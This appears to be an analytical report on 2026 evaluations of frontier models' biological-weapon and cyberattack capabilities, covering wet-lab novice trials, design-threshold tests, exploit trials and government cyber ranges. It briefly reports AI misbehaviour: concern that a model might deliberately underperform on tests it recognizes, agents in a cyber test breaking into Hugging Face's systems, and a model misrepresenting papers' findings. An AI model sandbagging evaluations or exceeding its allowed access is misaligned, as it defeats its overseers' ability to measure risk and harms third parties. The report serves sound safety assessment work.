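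Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, but it concluded only that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview crossed the threshold. It applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway. The company says that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it may analyze in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. This makes sense for managing one company's models, but people outside the company, including those worried about models without such safeguards, learn less about what the models can do.

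### Novices in a real laboratory

Two small trials in 2025 moved testing into a wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals. Anthropic's trial, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recruited Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab and asked them to make bacteria produce a marker molecule. The group with an AI model did somewhat better than the group with only the internet, but with five people in each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

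The research group Active Site ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

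The tasks used a harmless virus to represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means that AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

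The interval is wide because very few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial around expected success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting that effect.

Other measures favored the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis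 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would.

The models available to participants included Claude Opus 4 and, from August 7, GPT-5, both of which already had precautionary ratings. The researchers used them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. If these models made novices much more competent in the laboratory, the researchers had a fair chance of detecting it. The result suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI applied their stricter safeguards before the models had a large effect on novices, which is the purpose of a precautionary rating.

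### Why exam scores and laboratory results diverge

An exam question supplies the relevant facts in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and judge whether the model's answer is right. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment can show details a beginner wouldn't know to mention. However, using AI more didn't obviously help, since the heaviest users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

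Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and judging cell health by eye are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Between weeks two and eight, participants using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial only partly supports the usual explanation for the gap, which is that novices lack tacit knowledge. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials, proved much harder than the researchers had expected. The models often got these choices wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the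 internet group but was no more likely to ask for the correct ones. On this task, the models' errors held people back, in addition to any lack of manual skill.

Developers may be able to remove that obstacle faster than novices can acquire manual skill. That same summer, SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a test that involved designing DNA fragments. *ABC-Bench* (2026) compared eight frontier models with human experts on practical biology tasks, including DNA design and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. The models matched or exceeded the experts, and the researchers checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory. Better robots could also reduce the manual skill required, though someone would still have to obtain and run them. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still described the gap between AI's computational abilities and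 physical laboratory work as a significant constraint.

Trained scientists may get more from the models than novices do, because they can recognize bad suggestions and ask better questions. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a molecular cloning procedure 79-fold. Hong and colleagues think differences in expertise may explain why AI has sped up work by experienced researchers but gave little help to the participants in their own study.

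### How much the laboratory trial should reassure

Biologists, biosecurity specialists and forecasters with strong track records had predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI and 12 per cent without it would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), reported that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. On this view, benchmarks had made models look more dangerous than they were, because people took the fact that a model could answer an expert's question as a sign that it could make a novice competent.

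The same co-author warned that such trials may also underestimate the danger, because they measure the model together with the person using it. People may get better at using models, or someone may build tools that make the models easier to use. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had eight weeks, worked alone and could not study the tasks outside the laboratory, whereas a real attacker might have a year, some money and a partner with relevant training. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent in 2025 thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice, and an average across 77 mostly undergraduate volunteers is weak evidence of what such a person could do.

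The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. Nobody had to obtain a dangerous pathogen's DNA, avoid the attention of suppliers or the police, or turn a virus into a weapon. Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, which shows that some beginners can learn several of the necessary skills without a teacher or AI, so the baseline to which a model might add is above zero. Because the trial was easier in these ways, their success doesn't show that one novice in fifteen could make a biological weapon.

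The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn typical novices into competent laboratory workers within two months. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are better at some of the tasks where the earlier ones failed. The trial also didn't test people with laboratory training, and a model that saves them meaningful time may matter more than one that coaches beginners. Given these gaps, the precautionary ratings are reasonable, although the evidence doesn't establish that models have given novices the kind of help the thresholds describe.

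A newer trial could narrow this uncertainty, but such trials are slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. The METR article argues for running similar trials about twice a year to check whether developers are still interpreting the faster automated tests correctly. It suggests that a future gain of 15 percentage points would be easier to interpret now that researchers know how novices perform without AI. No one appears to have published results from a later wet-lab trial with novices. In November 2026, Reflection said it was in the early stages of running wet-lab trials for more capable models.

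## Design of new biological weapons

To copy a known weapon, a novice has to carry out a procedure that already works. A team creating a new weapon has no such procedure and probably needs specialists whom very few organizations could recruit. Anthropic and OpenAI have higher thresholds for models that could supply this expertise. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its best model was below its threshold but close to it. In September, OpenAI's Astra fell short on all four tests the company uses for its threshold.

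### What the higher thresholds require

A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold only if it can replace scarce specialists throughout a project, so one that just makes an expert team faster does not qualify.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on models that help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new text requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helps expert teams and could not replace such specialists seems to fit the old description better than the new one.

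OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't require replacement, since a model can also reach it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

### Why nobody can test for this directly

Testers can compare a model's advice about a known weapon with a procedure that worked, but no such procedure exists for a new weapon. Experts may approve a design that would fail or dismiss one that would work, and the only sure way to find out is to build it. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check experimentally whether the designs from its tests of Claude Mythos 5 would work.

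OpenAI thinks the main bottlenecks to creating a new biological weapon include having a creative idea and designing the pathogen. In each of its four design tests, the model must predict laboratory measurements that it has not seen, for a biological system that poses little or no danger. OpenAI introduced three of the tests with Astra, replacing two older design tests. These three use unpublished data, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

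The table gives the better score where OpenAI reported results for both ordinary Astra and a helpful-only version.

| Test | What the model predicts | Astra | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | How well altered shells of a harmless virus, used in gene therapy, package their contents | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 | How small changes to a human protein affect what it does | 0.40 | 0.60 |
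| Coronavirus cell entry | How well proteins from three bat coronaviruses get non-reproducing test viruses into cells with receptors from various mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Phage co-evolution | Which mutations will appear as a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside bacterial DNA | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

### What the distances mean

Astra came closest to the mark on AAV packaging. The score measures how well the model ranks the altered shells, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the true order. A simple method based on ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288, and Astra covered about three quarters of the distance from that score to the mark. But its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529, so Astra was no improvement on this test.

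On SHP2, the score rose from Sol's 0.30 to 0.40, which closed a third of the remaining gap. On coronavirus cell entry, it rose only from 0.43 to 0.45. The current gap is smallest on AAV packaging, but improvement has been fastest on SHP2, so which task is most worrying depends on how closeness is judged.

The phage scores are logarithms, which makes them look closer to the mark than they are. If OpenAI averages over mutations and uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model would need to assign the mutations that actually occurred about 24 times as much probability as Astra did to reach the mark.

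These distances depend on OpenAI's preliminary marks. OpenAI has not published reasoning that clearly favors 0.600 over 0.50 on AAV packaging, and Astra would have passed at 0.50. The coronavirus result depends less on the exact mark, since OpenAI would have to lower it from 0.75 to 0.45 for Astra to reach it.

A comparison with Anthropic shows how much the choice of cutoff matters. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs viral shells for gene therapy, developed AAV packaging tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic treats a result as notable if the model beats a simple use of ESM-2, and every Claude model it tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward has done so. OpenAI's cutoff is about twice its ESM-2 baseline. The tests use different data and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable. The cutoffs also serve different purposes, since Anthropic uses its own as an early warning, while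 OpenAI treats reaching its cutoff as a sign that a model may have reached the Critical level.

OpenAI concluded from the four results that Astra did not need a Critical rating. That conclusion is reasonable if a model that predicts these simple systems poorly would do even worse at designing a pathogen. But a model doesn't have to predict well to be useful to a team with a laboratory. Anthropic points out that predictions like those in its AAV test can serve as a filter, so that more of a team's experiments succeed. None of OpenAI's four tests measures creative ideation, which the company considers a bottleneck.

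Models have improved more clearly at other design-related work. In SecureBio's tests, agents try to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. On the same six tasks, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83 per cent of the published performance and Sol reached 69 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, without its biological safeguards, scored between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent depending on the task. A model that can rebuild specialized tools may be able to make up for some of its weakness at prediction.

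### The results for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and again rated it High rather than Critical in biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, described small net progress on the Critical-level tests. Mowshowitz thought the model probably did not deserve a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly. SecureBio found mixed changes in the model's biological capabilities and no distinct jump.

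OpenAI also tried new tests of abilities that its four main tests leave out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. In another, the model has to invent methods for computational biology and receives separate grades for their novelty and accuracy. In a third, the research group Sequitur had the model run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without further instructions. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result on the laboratory simulation.

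The most direct evidence on ideation came from two leading experts in pandemic science, who tried to get dangerous ideas out of a version of the model without safeguards. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. However, OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialized knowledge might. The Critical threshold concerns what an expert, who would ask better questions, could do with the model.

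A company's best model for biology may be a specialized one rather than its general-purpose flagship. One of OpenAI's specialized models, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, outperformed GPT-5.5 on beneficial biology tasks. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High but below Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the same four design tests for its successor.

### Why Anthropic found Mythos 5 hard to judge

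In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, and released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. It also said the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

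The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from a planning exercise about protecting crops. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to devise a defense against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

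Anthropic thinks access to the model may have erased the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation, but there were only six teams. If both kinds of team were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. Every team used the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

Mythos 5 was also compared with 57 people recruited from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. It beat at least three quarters of them at designing genetic sequences to score highly on an unknown measurement, and exceeded their 90th percentile at predicting how sequences would score.

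Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgment. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a user's plan but carried the plan out anyway, and it underestimated how errors build up over a long project. In a trial where five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack, participants reported moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic also expects models to do worse in real research than in short, well-defined tests.

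These weaknesses matter a great deal for CB-2, because a model that replaces a specialist for the whole project must also supply the specialist's judgment. They matter less for a team that already has someone with good ideas who can spot the model's mistakes. Such a team might gain a lot from Mythos 5 even though the model is below the threshold, so Anthropic's concern about the model is easier to defend than the exact position of the threshold.

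### Mythos 5.1 and the independent review

Anthropic treated its next major model, Claude Opus 5, as CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, which showed modest gains in biology and chemistry over both earlier models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 still lacked original ideas and strategic judgment. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, an error that only readers who knew the field were likely to notice.

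Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The Mythos 5 result was different, so the ranking of the two groups is weak evidence that either is better. Both exercises suggest that generalists with a model can come close to specialists on this kind of planning task.

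An independent review of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to cross CB-2, but criticized that judgment for relying heavily on slow, subjective evaluations by a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three chemists rated the model's help, so one different opinion could change the overall result. Two of them compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0, meaning it was no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search.

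The reliance on experts matters more because the automated tests no longer support a low rating. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's mark for AAV packaging and the lower of its two marks for sequence design. The reviewers suspected that the sequence test understated the model's ability. The model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens (the small units of text that models process), and the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times those resources. Mythos 5.1 improved when Anthropic allowed it 24 hours and two million tokens, but it also received reports on eight earlier attempts, so the extra time and tokens may not explain the gain.

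The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk, although it had given outside groups access to assess other kinds of risk. Outsiders did contribute to the evidence. Dyno scored the sequence tests, and Frontier Design Group worked on the crop exercise and interpreted its results. But neither role involved checking whether all the evidence, including what Anthropic keeps private, supports the conclusion about CB-2.

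Anthropic already acknowledged some of this in its system card for Mythos 5.1. The company considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient. It also says its confidence is modestly lower because the experts used an earlier helpful-only version whose weaknesses were probably somewhat worse than the final model's. Any resulting error would make the model look less capable than it is, which weakens the case for a rating below CB-2.

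### Protections below the threshold

Anthropic added safeguards even though it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. When Fable 5's filters detect a request for advanced biology research, they block the model's answer, and in Anthropic's own apps a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's full biological capabilities. It applied the same expanded restrictions to Mythos 5.1, but not to the weaker Opus 5.

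These filters can't protect against someone who steals the model. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security and warned that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected biological capabilities. It did not think states were prioritizing such attempts. The company rated the overall risk of catastrophe from new chemical and biological weapons as low but very uncertain, and higher than for any of its previous models.

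OpenAI kept its High biological safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's Critical rating for cyberattack had already brought stricter internal controls, so a Critical biology rating would have added less than it would for a model without them. Mowshowitz would have worried more about Astra's biology rating if the model had not already had the Critical cyber rating.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay prompted by the Mythos 5 decision, argues that developers should keep the current thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how much a model eases particular bottlenecks. With written levels, extra safeguards would depend less on a company's willingness to act early. The levels would need their own tests and cutoffs, but a developer could set them for narrower abilities, such as replacing a specialist at one stage of a project, without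 first deciding whether a model could replace one at every stage.

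## Cyberattack capability

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability to help with weapons work. They can install a real program on an isolated computer, tell the model to break into it, and see whether the attack works. Cyberattack is the only domain in which OpenAI has rated a model Critical. It did so in September 2026, nine months after judging that its newest coding model at the time did not reach even the lower rating of High.

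### How the rating rose

OpenAI rated its models low for cyberattack through 2024, on an earlier version of its scale. In December 2025, it judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, a model specialized for programming, had not reached High. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extended the rating to a general-purpose model for the first time.

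That step fits the UK AI Security Institute's view, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, that hacking ability increasingly appears as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If the institute is right, a developer can't stay below a cyber threshold just by not teaching its models to hack.

OpenAI also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On August 6, after a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical, and announced this the next day. On September 1, after more tests, it said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

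OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer, not all because of the rating. It stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after agents in a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. The August finding then led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28. In September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

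The main run therefore restarted four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. By the time the company had firm evidence of the ability, it considered the new safeguards ready, so it did not halt any more work when it confirmed the rating.

### The two conditions for Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to produce working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems "without human intervention." The second is to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a general goal. An exploit is a way to take advantage of a software flaw, and a hardened system has extra defenses against attack.

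OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states the finding more plainly, saying that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This resembles the first condition but is looser, because it omits the word "critical" and a person could still guide some steps. OpenAI's announcements do not specify which condition the company thinks Astra met, so the evidence has to be compared with both.

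### Attacks on a real browser and operating system

The best evidence for the first condition comes from two trials in which OpenAI's security experts directed Astra to attack widely used software. OpenAI gave the model a goal, the target's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (extra agents that work on parts of the task). The experts supervised the trials for safety and checked the results.

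In the first trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser. After 29 hours, it had a working attack that got past the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours, for a total of about 41 hours.

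In the second trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use them to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. This kind of exploit requires existing access to the computer, which an attacker can get through a browser attack, for example.

These trials leave little doubt that Astra can produce working zero-day exploits. It also came very close to doing so "without human intervention". The experts had to direct Astra to the official browser, but this gave it no technical help, and a real attacker would have learned to target that browser when the first attack failed.

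The trials are weaker evidence on the other parts of the condition. Two targets are fewer than the "many" it requires. OpenAI describes both as hardened, but outsiders can't check how strong the defenses were because it has withheld the targets' names and configurations. It has good reason to withhold them, since some users may not yet have installed a fix.

OpenAI's other tests cover more targets, most of them easier. In one, Astra successfully attacked 10 of 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's internal systems, compared with one for Sol. All but one of the flaws in this test were zero-days. However, OpenAI does not rely on this software as its main protection, so it may be less hardened than the browser and operating system. In a test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, Astra found and exploited two others that were previously unknown. It scored 100 per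 cent on the public version of that test, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training.

OpenAI did not break down its results by severity, so it is hard to say whether Astra can exploit flaws "of all severity levels". If the phrase means that a model can exploit the most serious flaws as well as minor ones, the browser attack is good evidence that Astra can.

### What Irregular found

Irregular, an outside company, describes a broader test in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It used 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some required finding a new flaw, while others could be solved by exploiting a known one. Irregular sorted the challenges in advance by expected difficulty.

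| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra's zero-days varied greatly in severity. One could let an attacker with network access to a widely used database system run commands on its server. Another let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. A third was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the computer.

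The difficulty labels are a poor guide to how well these models perform. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite challenges do seem to be harder, because Astra failed all seven, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if they were as difficult as the Hard ones. But with so few challenges, a model able to solve one Elite challenge in five would still fail all seven about 21 per cent of the time.

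Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical refer to hardened targets, so Irregular's results alone do not clearly show that Astra meets either one.

OpenAI's and Irregular's results can both be correct, because failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI gave Astra source code, dozens of subagents and more than a day to work. Irregular did not publish its time limits, and in the phone challenge the model had to reverse-engineer the software. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI uses "reasonably hardened" in its High threshold and "hardened" in its Critical threshold but gives neither term a measurable definition, and Irregular's "fully hardened" may be stricter than both.

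Irregular's finding does cast doubt on the word "many". Astra failed 140 of the 226 challenges, and the public evidence that it can defeat hardened software comes mainly from one browser and one operating system. The Critical rating is still reasonable, because a company that waited for proof across many systems would have to release a model under weaker safeguards while knowing that it could break into software that a very large number of people depend on. The rating is better evidence that Astra can defeat strong defenses than of how often it can do so.

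### Tests on whole networks

Breaking into one program is only part of a cyberattack. An intruder usually has to move from computer to computer, gain more access at each step, and recover when something fails. The second Critical condition covers this kind of operation.

Irregular tested Astra with ten long scenarios. Astra completed nine of them at least once and succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average, up from 27 per cent for Sol. In Irregular's separate, shorter exercises, Astra always succeeded at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It succeeded only 52 per cent of the time at evading detection, about the same as Sol's 51 per cent.

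The UK AI Security Institute has run the most demanding public tests of whole attacks, using simulated company networks (cyber ranges). It has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' exercises. No model had solved the institute's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time.

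Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It did not complete the attack on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first.

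| Tested in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

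GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37 per cent of the time. Completing Cooling Tower was stronger evidence, since no model had done it before. By then, the latest models had saturated the institute's tests, as The Decoder noted in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

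Both early networks were easier to attack than a real company's. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The AI Security Institute also gave the model some access to the network at the start of each attack. However, the tests may have understated the models' abilities, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens.

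The institute has also estimated the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. At that rate the time horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier rate. AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* notes that later models exceeded even the revised trend.

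### Zero Energy

The institute responded by building harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the hardest so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Sol never broke into it, but Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way.

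GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks had a median cost of $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At these prices, even a small criminal group could afford hundreds of attempts. The model's success also looks reliable under the test conditions. It succeeded in all 12 runs, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if its true success rate were 75 per cent.

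The test conditions favored the attacker. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, so their success rate might be lower from the planned starting point. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary user of Astra has to get past. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59 per cent. Other filters and monitors add protection, and OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

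The missing safeguards don't weaken the case for the rating, which concerns capability alone, but the lack of defenders is a problem for the second Critical condition. Zero Energy is a hardened network without active monitoring, while a company with good security would have people and software watching for intruders. Astra's flat score on Irregular's evasion exercises suggests that monitoring could make a large difference. However, the models had to find their own route through strong controls, which is close to what OpenAI means by a novel strategy.

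The AI Security Institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both models. This outside support is important because the institute does not sell the models and chose the test itself, but it came three months after OpenAI had rated Astra on thinner evidence. On the same day, the National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for all organizations.

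### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview five months before OpenAI rated Astra Critical. It announced the model on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected organizations, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and backed it with up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on several cyber tests, and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

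Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into one index, then compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

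The skeptics' comparison had two problems. Some of its results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a stronger version. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, so they could show little difference between the models.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organizations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But these organizations had also begun spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

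The partners' accounts are mixed. The browser maker Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools the project had used before.

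The curl result may mean that Mythos Preview is only slightly better at finding flaws, or that earlier tools had left very little to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in this area were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious. Both save a lot of work, because someone has to check every reported flaw before fixing it.

Anthropic's caution looks justified on this evidence, even if Mythos Preview was a smaller advance in finding flaws than the company suggested. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, and Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning flaws into attacks. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence against the danger, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and it was less capable than the version Anthropic restricted.

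Mythos Preview probably did not reach the level that OpenAI later called Critical. Its average success rate on Irregular's long scenarios was 29.2 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 and zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that these figures were comparable across companies. Sol, which OpenAI rated High, later scored 27 per cent, and Astra scored 59 per cent. If the scenarios stayed about the same, Mythos Preview was close to Sol and well short of Astra. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, although it might have rated High on OpenAI's scale, and OpenAI makes models at that level generally available.

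### Weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026, AI models also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

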